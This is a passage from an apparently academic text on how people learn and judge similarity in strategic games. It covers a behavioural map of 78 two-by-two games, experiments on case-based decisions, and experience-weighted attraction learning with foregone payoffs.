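Two games are *neighbours* if swapping two of one player's payoffs that differ by one point turns one game into the other. Camilo Moore and colleagues link two neighbours if the proportions in which people choose differ by no more than about five percentage points, with some allowance for sampling error. Games that are not neighbours count as similar if a chain of links connects them. Neighbours are not linked if the swap changes behaviour by more than this, and these missing links divide the 78 games into *similarity classes*.

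The method can also group games according to a theory, by linking neighbouring games whenever the theory prescribes the same action in both. Grouping them by Nash equilibrium gives three classes: 57 games with one equilibrium in which neither player randomises, 12 with two such equilibria, and 9 with none. Grouping the games by players' actual choices gives eight classes.

Four of the games show why the two maps differ. The first number in each cell is the row player's payoff.

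| Game | Both choose A | Row A, column B | Row B, column A | Both choose B | Row players choosing A | Column players choosing A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **g58** | 4, 4 | 2, 3 | 1, 1 | 3, 2 | 82% | 50% |
| **g59** | 4, 4 | 2, 2 | 1, 1 | 3, 3 | 87% | 50% |
| **g60** | 4, 4 | 2, 1 | 1, 2 | 3, 3 | 85% | 85% |
| **g70** | 4, 4 | 1, 2 | 3, 1 | 2, 3 | 52% | 52% |

All four games have the same two equilibria, both players choosing A and both choosing B, and both players do best when both choose A. Equilibrium theory therefore puts g60 and g70 in the same class, but 85 per cent of people chose A in g60, compared with 52 per cent in g70.

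The payoffs explain the gap. In g60, A is the better choice as long as the chance that the partner chooses A is above one quarter, so the most rewarding action is also the safe one. In g70, that chance must be above one half. A player who thinks the partner is equally likely to choose either action expects 2.5 from both, but only A risks the lowest payoff. So in g70, as in the stag hunts described earlier, the best outcome requires the riskier action.

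The other two games, g59 and g60, differ only by a single swap in the column player's payoffs, but the share of column players choosing A rises from 50 per cent in g59 to 85 per cent in g60. Row players have the same payoffs in g58, g59 and g60, and their choices hardly change, although half their partners choose B in g58 and g59 and few do in g60.

### Steps of reasoning and fairness

Of the theories, *level-k reasoning* comes closest to the behavioural map. A level-1 player chooses the best reply to a partner who picks at random, a level-2 player chooses the best reply to a level-1 player, and so on. In the version that fits best, a player whose two actions have the same average payoff chooses the one whose payoffs vary less.

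This theory groups games by how many steps of reasoning the players need to reach an equilibrium, and whether they reach one at all. In the game g7, the row player's best action is A whatever the column player does. The column player gets 3 from A and 4 from B if the row player chooses A, and 2 from A and 1 from B otherwise. Both actions average 2.5, so at level 1 she takes the steadier one, A. She sees that B is better only if she first works out what the row player will do. Equilibrium theory treats g7 like a game in which both players have an obviously best action, but people did not. In the class that contains g7, one player's choices were concentrated on a single action and the other's were more evenly split.

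Camilo Moore and colleagues compare the maps using an index that is 1 for a perfect match and about 0 for a match no better than chance. The level-k map scores 0.68, the Nash equilibrium map 0.36, and a map based on which players have dominated actions 0.32.

Level-k fails mainly in ten games, which form four small classes. In most of them, level-k reasoning and fairness favour different choices. Camilo Moore and colleagues define a *near-equal split* as the most equal of the outcomes that neither player could improve on without hurting the other. In the prisoner's dilemma, a level-1 player defects, but the near-equal split is mutual cooperation, and about 30 per cent of people cooperated. That rate is high enough to separate the dilemma from games in which level-1 reasoning leads to a fair outcome. In g70, the near-equal split requires both players to choose A, which level-1 players avoid.

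Fairness alone predicts the map poorly, with a score of 0.03. It matters where it conflicts with level-k reasoning, and many individuals seem to use both. For most people whose best-fitting rule was level-1 reasoning or near-equal split, the two rules together account for over 90 per cent of choices. Such a high figure is partly to be expected, because there are only two actions, so one of the rules must match the choice whenever they disagree. But Camilo Moore and colleagues report that few other pairs of rules do as well.

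A rule can also predict choices well without showing which games people treat as similar. The level-1 rule with its tie-break correctly predicts the most common choice in 136 of the 144 roles, more than any other rule. Yet it puts all 78 games in a single class, because one can move from any game to any other in steps that never change the rule's recommendation. To find the boundaries between classes, one has to look at how strongly people favour an action as well as which action they favour.

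Judging by the map, the famous games seem unusual. The class that contains the prisoner's dilemma has four games, the stag hunt's has three, and the standard battle of the sexes is alone in its class. The largest class has 36 games, most of them seldom studied. The map may also hold for games with payoffs other than 1 to 4. Camilo Moore and colleagues tested it on about 40 coordination games with payoffs between 0 and 50, taken from an experiment by Zhu and colleagues (2025), and play matched the map's predictions in nearly all of them.

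### Choosing alike without learning alike

Two games can be in the same class even if no player connects them. A level-1 player works out each game afresh from its payoffs. If she chooses A in two games because A has the higher average payoff in both, she plays them the same way, but experience in one need not affect her play in the other. A forecaster can use the map to predict which games will look alike in the data, but it doesn't show which past games a player would learn from, because the players had nothing to learn in the experiment.

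The chains also pose a problem because each link allows a small difference in behaviour, and these can add up. In the largest class, the share of people following the level-1 rule is about two thirds in some roles and much higher in others. A model of learning that treated all 36 games as interchangeable would ignore these differences.

Other evidence suggests that people respond to features unrelated to a game's strategic structure. Di Guida and Devetag (2013), in *Feature-Based Choice and Similarity Perception in Normal-Form Games*, call these *descriptive* features, which an experimenter can change without changing the equilibria. One example is an action that is attractive and fairly safe, and another is an outcome that is attractive to both players, whether or not it is an equilibrium.

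Suppose one action pays 6 if the partner goes left and 4 if the partner goes right, while the other action always pays 5. Change the 6 and 4 to 9 and 1. The first action is still better exactly when left is more likely than right, so the choice is the same for a player who predicts her partner's move and cares only about average payoffs. But the first action now looks much riskier. Di Guida and Devetag found that people chose similarly in games that shared descriptive features like this one, whether or not the games had the same strategic structure.

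The two features closely resemble the rules behind the map of 78 games, since the tie-break favours steady payoffs and both players often like the near-equal split. Di Guida and Devetag instead suggest that people may be using a simplified picture of the game that mostly leaves out the partner's motives. Someone who picks the action with the best average payoff makes the same choice whether she expects her partner to choose at random or isn't thinking about a partner at all, so level-1 choices are weak evidence that people reason about others. Games like g7 provide better evidence because the second step changes the answer.

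### Giving people past cases to use

Case-based theory claims more specifically that people score an action by adding up its past payoffs, weighted by similarity. This is hard to test in a game because the other players are learning too, so several experimenters have used problems with only one decision maker.

In *An Experiment on Case-Based Decision Making* (Grosskopf, Sarin and Watson, 2015), 133 students each acted as a monopolist in 30 unrelated markets and chose to produce 50, 100, 150 or 200 units. For each market, they saw four past scenarios, one for each quantity. Each scenario showed the profit earned and five market conditions, such as humidity or tourist numbers. Symbols replaced the values of the conditions, so students could tell whether a condition was the same as before but not how far it differed. This made it natural to judge similarity by counting matches. In the example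 below, a case-based monopolist chooses 100 units, the quantity from scenario 2.

| Past scenario | Conditions that match the present market | Profit | Profit × share of matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 of 5 | 2,380 | 1,428 |
| 2 | 3 of 5 | 3,880 | 2,328 |
| 3 | 1 of 5 | 5,580 | 1,116 |
| 4 | 1 of 5 | 4,240 | 848 |

The main alternative to choosing by similarity is to copy the scenario with the highest profit, here scenario 3. The two rules disagree in 23 of the 30 markets. About half the students saw the conditions in the current market, and the rest couldn't use similarity because they didn't see them. Within each group, some learned their profit after each choice and others only at the end. The table covers the 72 students who saw current conditions. Random choice would be right a quarter of the time.

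| | Right more often than chance | Right more than half the time |
|---|---|---|
| Profits shown at the end, similarity rule | 32 of 33 | 13 of 33 |
| Profits shown at the end, highest-profit rule | 20 of 33 | 3 of 33 |
| Profits shown at once, similarity rule | 31 of 39 | 10 of 39 |
| Profits shown at once, highest-profit rule | 34 of 39 | 8 of 39 |

The similarity rule did clearly better than the other rule when students had to wait for their results, and the two did about equally well when they didn't. Even when students had to wait, the similarity rule was wrong at least half the time for 20 of 33 students.

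The rival rule also leads to the same choice as the averaged version of case-based theory in this experiment. Each quantity appeared in only one scenario, so similarity has no effect in the averaged version, and both rules select the most profitable scenario. The experiment therefore tests the summed version against the averaged one as much as it tests case-based choice against a simpler rule, and the results support the summed version only when feedback is late.

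The experiment also can't distinguish the formula from cruder ways of using similarity. Karl Schlag suggested to the experimenters that people might pick the scenario with the most matches and use profit only to break ties. This rule makes the same prediction as the formula in all but three markets. The results show that many students paid attention to similarity, but they don't show that students multiplied it by profit.

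### When one case is evidence about another

A case-based decision maker judges an action by the results of that action or similar ones. A Bayesian also asks whether one result is evidence about another. Radoc, Sugden and Turocy (2019, *Correlation neglect and case-based decisions*) looked for a difference between the two with 226 participants at the University of East Anglia. Participants saw a blue board and a yellow board, each with 100 closed boxes. Either 30 or 10 of the boxes on a board were worth £20, and the rest were worth nothing. After seeing five boxes opened on each board, participants stated the lowest price at which they would sell the chance to open a random box on one of the boards.

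In one treatment, the two boards had the same winning boxes, so a win on yellow was as good a sign for blue as a win on blue. In another, one board had 30 winners and the other had 10, so a win on yellow was evidence that blue had only 10. In a third, the boards were independent. Radoc and colleagues expected a case-based person to store the colours separately and give less weight to wins on the board she was not valuing. Among people with equally strong evidence, those whose wins came on the board they were valuing would then have asked for more. They found no significant evidence of this in either correlated treatment (p = 0.33 when the boards matched, 0.41 when they were opposites).

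This is weak evidence against the theory, as Radoc and colleagues say. Some comparisons involved groups of only three or four people. The screen also told people after each draw what the same box meant for the other board, for example that it was a winning box there too. Under the version of the theory with hypothetical cases, a person would store that information as a second case and so behave much like a Bayesian.

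In the treatment with opposite boards, people who had seen two wins on their own board and none on the other gave their board a median value of £5.00. People who had seen no wins on their own board and two on the other gave theirs £6.00, even though its average winnings, given the chances, were only £2.23, compared with £5.78 for the first group. Yet when asked how likely they were to win, the same participants gave answers that moved in the right direction in all three treatments. Radoc and colleagues suspect that people could not manage to set a price and think about a negative link at the same time. If so, the prices alone would wrongly suggest that people had missed the link between the boards.

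Choices between options may bring out case-based behaviour more readily than prices do. Radoc and colleagues cite an experiment by Charness and Levin (2005) in which a winning draw from one urn was a reason to switch to the other. People tended to stay with the same urn after a win and switch after a loss. Case-based theory predicts this, but so does any form of reinforcement learning.

In a later experiment, Radoc (2024, *Colour-coded decisions*) made colour irrelevant by taking all draws from a single cage in full view of the 176 participants. They watched five draws in rounds marked blue and five in rounds marked yellow, then priced a blue or a yellow ticket for a further draw. Someone who ignored colour would value both tickets equally, while a case-based decision-maker would prefer the colour that had won more often. On average, participants asked £5.77 for the colour that had won less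 often and £4.66 for the colour that had won more often.

This looks like the *gambler's fallacy*, the belief that a run of losses makes a win more likely. People used colour to sort the rounds, as the theory allows, but drew the opposite conclusion from the one it predicts. The basic formula can't produce this, because similarity weights are never negative. People asked significantly more for blue when yellow had won more often, but the premium for yellow when blue had won more often was not significant. Radoc concludes that case-based theory does not apply to simple decisions where the cues carry no information.

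### Measuring the weights directly

All these tests assume a similarity function, so a failed prediction could mean that the function is wrong and not the theory. *Making Case-Based Decision Theory Directly Observable* (Bleichrodt, Filko and colleagues, 2017) gives a way to measure similarity weights without assuming their form. The experimenter changes the result of one past case until a person is indifferent between two options, then does the same with another case. The case that needs the smaller change has the larger weight.

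In one experiment, Dutch students chose between a gamble on house prices in South Holland and a gamble on apartment prices in North Brabant. They saw how much prices had recently grown elsewhere, including 15.9 per cent a year for houses in North Holland and 6 per cent for houses in Limburg. One student became indifferent between the gambles when the Limburg figure rose to 19.8 per cent, an increase of 13.8 points. If lowering the North Holland figure by 6.9 points would have had the same effect, a point of growth in North Holland would count for twice as much in her choice as a point in Limburg.

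The weights made sense. Good results for North Holland houses favoured the South Holland gamble, and good results for apartments in Utrecht favoured the Brabant one. In the experiment with 53 students, the theory failed one test. The formula assumes that a case's weight doesn't depend on what else the person remembers, but the weight of the Limburg houses changed when students also saw a figure for apartments in Utrecht. Bleichrodt and colleagues plausibly suggest that a house seems less relevant to an apartment once there is another apartment to compare it with. The theory passed every test in a second experiment, which used simpler cases but had only 23 students.

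If the first result holds up, how similar two situations seem depends on which other situations the player faces. A player might then treat two stag hunts as alike when a series of games also contains prisoner's dilemmas, but as different when it contains only stag hunts. A fixed similarity function could not represent this effect, because it would assign the pair the same similarity in both series.

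### Fitting similarity to recorded play

Games again pose the problem that other people's choices affect the results. *Predicting human cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma using case-based decision theory* addresses it by simulating whole groups of case-based players and comparing them with real ones. The real players took part in an experiment by Camera and Casari (2009), in which groups of four played a prisoner's dilemma and changed partners at random within the group. After each round there was a 95 per cent chance of another. Players earned 25 each if both cooperated and 10 each if both defected. If only one defected, the defector earned 30 and the cooperator 5. The treatments differed in what players could learn about their partners, such as their identity or past choices, and the simulated players judged similarity from the same information.

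The best-fitting aspiration level lies between the payoffs from mutual defection and mutual cooperation, which helps explain how cooperation can restart in a group that has been defecting. If the level is 15, each round of mutual defection, which pays 10, lowers the score for defecting by 5. A player who has never cooperated gives cooperation a score of zero, so she will soon try it. If her partner cooperates too, the score for cooperation rises by 10, and if not, it falls by 10.

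The simulations used a fifth as many parameters as the statistical model that Camera and Casari estimated, and followed the average rate of cooperation more closely. *Predicting human cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma using case-based decision theory* also forecasts that cooperation would begin to rise if the game went on for longer, especially where players see their partners' past choices but not who they are. An experiment on that forecast would be a better test than the fit, because the parameters were estimated from the data they were supposed to explain. The simulations were also meant to match only group averages, which a mix of players with very different rules could produce.

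Case-based learning also describes play well in two-by-two games whose only equilibrium requires both players to choose at random. In the model, a past round's similarity to the current one can depend on how recent it is and how the opponent was playing at the time. Overall, the model predicts choices in these games better than reinforcement learning or a version of experience-weighted attraction, including choices not used in the estimation. In individual games, it does about as well as reinforcement learning.

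The estimated similarity weights depend on the kind of game, so weights estimated in one kind can't simply be applied to another. In constant-sum games, the opponent's behaviour counts for more than recency, while in the other games the reverse is true. Players in constant-sum games have good reason to study their opponents because they can exploit any regularity in the opponent's choices. This agrees with the evidence that some players look for patterns.

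In LiCalzi and Mühlenbernd's model of feature-weighted categorised play, the similarity between games depends on their payoffs. Players sort games by temptation, risk and efficiency, each with its own weight. These features closely resemble the greed, fear and cooperators' gain in Schmidt and colleagues' study of prisoner's dilemmas. Lowering the top payoff of the first prisoner's dilemma above from 12 to 5, which made it a stag hunt, cuts greed from 5 to −2 and leaves the other two features unchanged. The two games will therefore seem very different to a player who attends mostly to greed, but nearly identical to one who attends mostly to the other features.

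LiCalzi and Mühlenbernd tested the model on 45 symmetric games. On 24 of them, its round-by-round error was 0.022, against 0.055 for the next best model. They also considered the series of similar games from earlier experiments. These are hard for any single model to fit because players came to ignore the payoffs in Rankin and colleagues' stag hunts but not in Schmidt and colleagues' dilemmas. A feature like greed could explain this difference, since it is negative in every one of the stag hunts and positive in every dilemma.

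### What a good fit can prove

A model with a free similarity function can fit many different patterns of choice. With equal weights, the case-based formula gives the same totals as reinforcement learning, and if the weight falls with age, it resembles reinforcement learning with forgetting. When the two fit individual games about equally well, as they do in the games with random equilibria, we can't tell from the data whether players are judging similarity at all. Fitted parameters can also reflect things they were not meant to measure. In the simulations of Camera and Casari's groups, the best-fitting chance of remembering a past round was higher in treatments that gave players more information. People may recall detailed events more easily, as the model suggests, or the parameter may be compensating for some other difference between the treatments.

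There is also little suitable data. Few experiments change the game often enough to show which past rounds matter, and those that do have already shaped the theories. LiCalzi and Mühlenbernd knew the results of the stag hunts and the dilemmas before they built their model. Predicting the results of a new series of games would be a stronger test, especially if the weights came from a separate group of players.

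The largest gap in the evidence is that none of the fitted experiments changed only how similar two games seemed. Their designers changed the payoffs, which affect both how similar the games seem and which actions are sensible. A player who responds less to a distant game may judge it less relevant, or may have worked out that the best action there is different.

The map of 78 games could provide a cleaner test. Game g59 is one swap away from both g58 and g60, but people play it like g58 and not like g60. An experimenter could show one group many rounds of g59 in which partners choose B, show another group nothing, and then ask both groups what they expect partners to do in g58 and g60. Seeing those rounds should affect expectations equally in the two games if players judge similarity by distance between payoffs, but more in g58 if they apply their experience according to the similarity classes.

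## Learning from the payoffs of actions not taken

A case-based player who hunted hare and saw her partner hunt stag could remember stag as a success even though she didn't try it, and that could reverse her next choice. The two standard accounts of learning differ completely on how much such an imagined result should count relative to a real one. A reinforcement learner adds up only the payoffs she received, so she learns nothing about actions she didn't take. A belief learner keeps no record of payoffs, but she chooses as though she had tried every action in every round and counted each result in full. Economists can therefore measure learning from hypothetical events by estimating the weight people give to foregone payoffs.

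### The experience-weighted attraction rule

Camerer and Ho (1999), in *Experience-weighted attraction learning in normal form games*, proposed a rule that contains both kinds of learning as special cases. Each action has an *attraction*, a number that rises and falls with experience and determines how likely the player is to choose the action. After round t, the attraction of action j is

A_j(t) = [φ × N(t − 1) × A_j(t − 1) + w_j(t) × π_j(t)] / N(t),

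where N(t) = φ × (1 − κ) × N(t − 1) + 1. The symbols mean the following.

- π_j(t) is what action j paid in round t, or would have paid, given what the others did.
- w_j(t) is 1 if the player chose action j and δ if she didn't. δ is the weight on foregone payoffs.
- φ is the share of an old attraction that survives into the next round. At φ = 1 she forgets nothing.
- N(t) is the experience weight, which measures how much past evidence the attractions contain.
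- κ sets how attractions grow. At κ = 1 they are running totals, and at κ = 0 they are averages.

The player then chooses action j with probability exp(λA_j) / Σ exp(λA_k), where the sum is over all her actions and λ measures how sharply she responds to differences in attraction.

The rule is reinforcement learning when δ = 0, and fictitious play with less weight on older rounds when δ = 1 and κ = 0. Most people had regarded learning about payoffs and learning about opponents as different kinds of process, but the rule puts them on a single scale.

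### Two rounds of a stag hunt

In one stag hunt, stag pays 7 against a stag hunter and 0 against a hare hunter, while hare pays 5 against a stag hunter and 4 against a hare hunter. Suppose a player forgets nothing, keeps running totals that start at zero, and has λ = 0.2. In round 1 she hunts hare and her partner hunts stag, so she earns 5 but would have earned 7 by hunting stag. In round 2 she hunts stag and a new partner hunts hare, so she earns 0 but would have earned 4 by hunting hare.

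| Weight on foregone payoffs | Stag and hare totals after round 1 | Chance of stag next | Stag and hare totals after round 2 | Chance of stag next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| δ = 0 | 0 and 5 | 27% | 0 and 5 | 27% |
| δ = 0.5 | 3.5 and 5 | 43% | 3.5 and 7 | 33% |
| δ = 1 | 7 and 5 | 60% | 7 and 9 | 40% |

At δ = 0 she learns nothing from the second round, because stag paid zero and she ignores what hare would have paid. At δ = 1 she moves towards stag after meeting a stag hunter and back towards hare after meeting a hare hunter. Dividing her final totals by two gives 3.5 for stag and 4.5 for hare. Without forming any belief, she has arrived at the payoffs that a belief learner would expect if he thought that half of all partners hunt stag.

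The example also shows a weakness of the rule, which is that its predictions depend on the zero point of the payoffs unless δ is 1, much as predictions in case-based choice depend on the aspiration level. Adding 10 points to every payoff in the game changes nobody's best reply. It leaves the chance of stag after round 1 at 60 per cent if δ = 1, but lowers it from 43 to 21 per cent if δ = 0.5 and from 27 to 5 per cent if δ = 0. Camerer and colleagues subtract the lowest payoff in a game from all the others before they fit the rule. This is a reasonable convention, but the estimate of δ partly depends on it.

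### Estimates of the weight

Camerer and Ho estimated the rule on part of the data from three sets of experiments and used it to predict the rest. The estimates of δ were generally around 0.5, and those of φ were between 0.8 and 1. The full rule generally did better than both special cases, although belief learning did better in some constant-sum games. An earlier version, *Experience-weighted Attraction Learning in Normal Form Games* (1997), reports that reinforcement models often fitted the estimation data better than belief models but predicted the remaining data worse.

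Although δ is about a half overall, the estimates that Camerer and colleagues plotted from 20 data sets were scattered over most of the possible range. Estimates for many of the games whose only equilibrium requires random choice clustered near reinforcement learning, with a low δ.

In another comparison, Camerer and colleagues fitted several models to 70 per cent of the people in each of seven games and forecast the choices of the other 30 per cent. The table gives the share of choices each model predicted correctly, for five of the games and all seven together. The reinforcement model here also accounts for how much payoffs vary. The "continental divide" is a coordination game in which small differences in early play decide where a group ends up.

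| Game | Full rule | Weighted fictitious play | Reinforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continental divide | 47% | 25% | 45% |
| Median action | 79% | 82% | 74% |
| Traveller's dilemma | 43% | 36% | 41% |
| Patent race | 65% | 53% | 65% |
| Random equilibrium only | 36% | 34% | 33% |
| All seven, same parameters | 49% | 40% | 46% |

The full rule predicts only slightly better than reinforcement learning on this measure, and no better in the patent race. A stricter measure is the probability a model assigned to the choices people actually made. On that measure, when all seven games had to share one set of parameters, the full rule was the best of the three models and reinforcement learning was the worst. A model that ignores foregone payoffs can thus still predict the most likely choice fairly often, but the probabilities it assigns to the other choices are much too high or too low.

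When each imagined payoff gets a weight of one half, their total weight grows with the number of actions. In a stag hunt, which has two actions, the one imagined payoff gets half the weight of the real payoff. In a game with seven actions, the six imagined payoffs together get three times the weight of the real one.

Camerer and colleagues suggest that a fast, automatic process reinforces the action taken, while in a slower, deliberate process the player considers whether another action would have been better. δ would then measure the strength of the deliberate process. The estimates fit this interpretation but don't establish it, because a player who thought only about other people's behaviour could make the same choices.

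### A weight that adjusts itself

If δ varies between games, an estimate from old games is of little use in a new one. Camerer and colleagues responded with a *self-tuning* version, which replaces the fixed parameters with formulas based on each player's experience.

The main formula measures surprise, meaning how far the opponent's latest choice departs from their whole record. S is the sum of the squared differences between the two, and φ = 1 − S/2. Suppose an opponent makes the same choice for nine rounds and switches in the tenth. The two choices now have shares of 0.9 and 0.1 in the record, and 0 and 1 in the latest round, so S = 0.81 + 0.81 = 1.62. φ falls to 0.19, and the player discards most of what she had learned.

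δ is φ divided by the number of actions that players mix in equilibrium. In a game with an equilibrium in which nobody randomises, that number is 1, so δ is 1 against a perfectly steady opponent and 0.19 after the sudden switch. In a game where players must randomise between two actions, δ can never exceed 0.5. Camerer and colleagues chose the division because it matches the low estimates in such games. They explain the link with surprise as a tendency to cling to one's own past choices when conditions change quickly.

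The self-tuning version, which has one free parameter, predicted 51 per cent of choices across the seven games, slightly more than the full rule, which has five. This is good evidence for the self-tuning version as a whole but not for its formula for δ, which Camerer and colleagues describe as less important empirically than the one for φ.

Another version makes δ depend on the payoffs. The player gives full weight to an unchosen action that would have paid at least as much as she received and no weight to one that would have paid less. In the two rounds above, she missed a better payoff both times, so she would learn like the player with δ = 1. Once her group settles on stag, she earns 7 each round, ignores the 5 she could have earned from hare, and learns by reinforcement alone. In this version, one person can look like a belief learner early in a session and a reinforcement learner at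 the end. Estimates of a single δ would then differ between games partly because people make more mistakes in some games than in others.

### How far choices reveal the weight

These estimates all come from choices, and different learning rules often lead to the same choices. Suppose a group has hunted stag for ten rounds. A player's payoff totals are 70 for stag and 0 for hare if δ = 0, and 70 and 50 if δ = 1. At λ = 0.2, the player hunts stag at least 98 per cent of the time in either case. Only rounds in which the unchosen action would have paid more, or nearly as much, help to distinguish the rules, and such rounds become rare as people learn.

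Salmon (2001), in *An Evaluation of Econometric Models of Adaptive Learning*, simulated players who followed known learning rules and applied four standard statistical approaches to their choices. All four had difficulty identifying the rule that had produced the data.

Camerer and colleagues draw a more favourable conclusion from the same work and from a similar study by Cabrales and Garcia-Fontes. They argue that if people followed one of the simpler rules, estimating the full rule would generally reveal this in many games, given enough data. So when the estimate of δ is between 0 and 1, neither simple rule is likely to be right. This argument supports the finding that people do something in between more strongly than it supports any particular estimate of δ.

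Salmon later ran an experiment to collect other kinds of data. Salmon's *Evidence for Learning to Learn Behavior in Normal Form Games* found support for the idea that people change their decision rule as they play. If they do, a single δ for a whole session averages over different ways of learning and may not describe any of them.

Wilcox (2006), in *Theories of Learning in Games and Heterogeneity Bias*, showed that estimating one set of parameters for everybody when players differ can strongly bias the results towards reinforcement learning.

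A reinforcement model can fit much better than a belief model even when players learn nothing from their payoffs. For example, two players may face partners who make the same choices in every round, but one player likes risk and always hunts stag, while the other dislikes it and always hunts hare. A belief model with common parameters must predict the same choice for both, because they have seen the same partner choices. A reinforcement model uses each player's own past choices, so it soon predicts stag for the first and hare for the second.

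The bias also lowers the estimate of δ in the full rule. Camerer and colleagues cite an earlier version of Wilcox's result and accept that the bias may explain the low estimates in games with random equilibria.

The available data favour reinforcement learning in another way. *Comparing Learning Models With Ideal Micro Experimental Data Sets* argues that a comparison is fully fair only if each model has the data it needs. Reinforcement learning needs only a player's actions and payoffs, which every experiment records. Belief learning also needs the player's beliefs, but most experimenters don't ask for them, so modellers have to substitute a formula, and any error in the formula counts against belief learning.

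*Learning and Equilibrium* (Fudenberg and Levine, 2009) leaves out most of this work, chiefly for lack of space but also because of Salmon's and Wilcox's findings. Those findings don't seem to justify dismissing all the evidence. The known biases push estimates of δ towards 0, and the estimates are usually well above 0 anyway, so it is fairly safe to conclude that people learn from payoffs they did not receive. Whether they learn less from them than from real payoffs is much less certain, because bias alone could pull the estimate down towards a half even if the true value were 1.

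Psychologists who study repeated choices by one person are also unsure how much weight people give to foregone payoffs. Models that predict only the next choice imply that foregone payoffs get less weight than received ones, as one would expect if attention is limited or direct experience is more vivid, while models that simulate a whole sequence of choices imply equal weight. This may be because next-choice models use the person's last choice, so any tendency to repeat choices out of inertia can be misread as extra learning from the payoff received.

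### Showing people what they missed

Experimenters can avoid some of these problems by showing foregone payoffs to some people and hiding them from others. This information can be very valuable. In a grid of 400 buttons, each with a different fixed payoff from 1 to 400, someone who sees all the payoffs can find the best button after one press, while someone who sees only the payoff of the button she pressed may search for a long time and settle on one that is good but not the best.

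Seeing foregone payoffs, the payoffs of actions not taken, can also mislead people. Grosskopf, Yechiam and Erev (2006), in *Foregone with the wind*, studied people who chose repeatedly between options with unknown payoffs. Seeing foregone payoffs could make them take more risks, but the effect disappeared with experience. In later work, seeing foregone payoffs also increased risk-taking when the risky option carried a rare but large loss.

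Suppose a safe option pays 0, while a risky one pays 1 nine times in ten and loses 15 otherwise, and so loses 0.6 on average. People who choose the safe option and see only their own payoff have nothing to regret, but those who also see the foregone payoff learn in nine rounds out of ten that the risky option would have paid more.

Foregone payoffs can help players tell a good choice from a lucky one. In a *rent-seeking contest*, players spend money for a chance to win a prize, and each player's chance equals her share of the total spending. People typically spend more than the equilibrium amount. If the prize is 100 and the other player spends 20, spending 60 earns 15 on average and spending 25 earns about 31. But a player who spends 60 and wins gains 40, while one who spends 25 and doesn't win loses 25, so after a few rounds of real payoffs, players can easily conclude that spending 60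 is better.

In *Learning in Rent-Seeking Contests with Payoff Risk and Foregone Payoff Information*, Masiliūnas (2023) removed two sources of noise in players' payoffs, chance and round-to-round changes in opponents' spending. Foregone payoffs address the second because they let a player compare several amounts against the same opponents' spending. Average spending matched the equilibrium only when players saw foregone payoffs and the prize no longer depended on luck. So spending above the equilibrium may be partly a failure to learn from noisy results, which people can overcome with better information.

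In an experiment reported in *You don't want to know what you're missing* (Otto and Love, 2010), people chose repeatedly between options that were better in the short run and options that earned more in the long run. Those who were also shown the rewards from options they had not chosen did much worse at maximising their long-run gains.

Suppose a quick option pays 3 points more than a patient one in every round, but each patient choice raises all later payoffs by 1 point. Over 50 rounds, always choosing the patient option earns 1,075 points more than always choosing the quick one. Yet after every patient choice, the player sees that the quick option would have paid 3 points more. Otto and Love could explain the behaviour of groups and individuals with a single reinforcement rule that combines received and forgone rewards, without a separate force such as temptation.

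### When players must work out what they missed

The same problem arises in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, even if nobody shows players the foregone payoffs. With payoffs of 12, 7, 4 and 0, a player who has cooperated with a cooperator for ten rounds has earned 70 points, and defecting would have earned her 12 in each round. If she compares running totals and gives foregone payoffs a weight δ above 7/12 (about 0.58), she learns to defect. Yet in the sessions that Fudenberg and Karreskog Rehbinder analysed, players almost always kept cooperating after a round of mutual cooperation.

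The most likely explanation is that players consider what another plan would have earned over a whole match, rather than what another action would have earned in one round. Against a conditional cooperator, defecting from the start would have earned a player less over the match than cooperating did, so the foregone payoff of that plan gives her no reason to defect at any δ. But to calculate that payoff, she has to guess how her partner would have reacted. Camerer and colleagues usually apply the rule to single-round actions, though they acknowledge that strategies may depend on the history of play.

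Players can also lack information about the round they have just played. Suppose that hare always pays 3, so that a hare hunter can't tell from her payoff whether stag would have paid 7 or 0. Ho, Wang and Camerer (2008), in *Individual Differences in EWA Learning with Partial Payoff Information*, tried three assumptions about what a player does in such cases:

- She uses the last payoff she actually received from stag, say 7.
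- She guesses correctly what stag would have paid this time.
- She averages the possibilities, which gives 3.5.

All three assumptions improved the rule's predictions, so even players who don't know their foregone payoffs seem to form some estimate of them. The second assumption can't be true of everyone, but it may approximate players who read their partners well. Ho and colleagues also estimated the parameters separately for each player, which avoids the bias from pooling different people. The players fell into two groups, neither of which matched standard reinforcement or belief learning.

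People may go further and consider how their own choice will change what the other player does next. In *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (Sohail, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), 67 people played 150 rounds of an inspection game. They played an employee who chooses whether to work or shirk, while the employer chooses whether to inspect. The employer was a program that anticipated their choices, though they believed it was a person.

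Reinforcement learning and fictitious play described players' choices less well than a model in which players learn both what the employer tends to do and how their own shirking affects later inspections. That model outperformed one of random equilibrium play with no learning by 2.3 standard errors, a solid but not overwhelming margin. The program the players faced rewarded this kind of foresight, so the result may not carry over to more ordinary opponents. The attraction rule, by contrast, calculates the foregone payoff from shirking with the employer's choice held fixed, so it leaves out any inspection that shirking might have brought in the next round.

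## Learning by reasoning alone

The learning rules in the previous section change a player's choices only after she finds out how a round went. Even a foregone payoff depends on the result, because a player who hunted hare can't tell what stag would have earned until she knows what her partner did. If an experimenter hides the results, these rules predict that she will keep choosing as she did at the start, but in several experiments people improved without seeing results.

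### A guessing game with hidden results

Nagel's *Unraveling in Guessing Games* (1995) introduced the standard experiment on the guessing game that Mengel and Sciubba later used. If the target is two thirds of the average and a player expects an average of 50, she should choose 33. If she expects everyone else to reason that way, she should choose 22. She can repeat this reasoning in her head, lowering her choice to 15 and so on down to 0.

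In *"Learning" with no feedback in a competitive guessing game*, Weber (2003) had people play a competitive guessing game ten times without telling them any results until the end. In the first round, they chose much as people do in the ordinary version. By the tenth, the average choice was significantly lower, so they had moved towards the equilibrium without any new information. According to *Distracting from Equilibrium* (Di Guida, Marchiori and colleagues, 2024), they moved less than players who see results usually do.

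Seeing results helps players because the winning number depends on how far the others have reasoned. If the average is 35, the target is 23, and a player who has reasoned her way down to 10 is further from it than one who stopped at 33. A player who sees the average can start her next step of reasoning from 35, while a player without results has to guess where to start.

*Estimating depth of reasoning in a repeated guessing game with no feedback* (Runco, 2012) used Weber's data to estimate each player's level of reasoning in every round. Most players stayed at the same level from one round to the next or moved up by one or two. Those at the two lowest levels were the most likely to move up. In some versions of the estimate, players at the highest levels fairly often dropped to lower ones.

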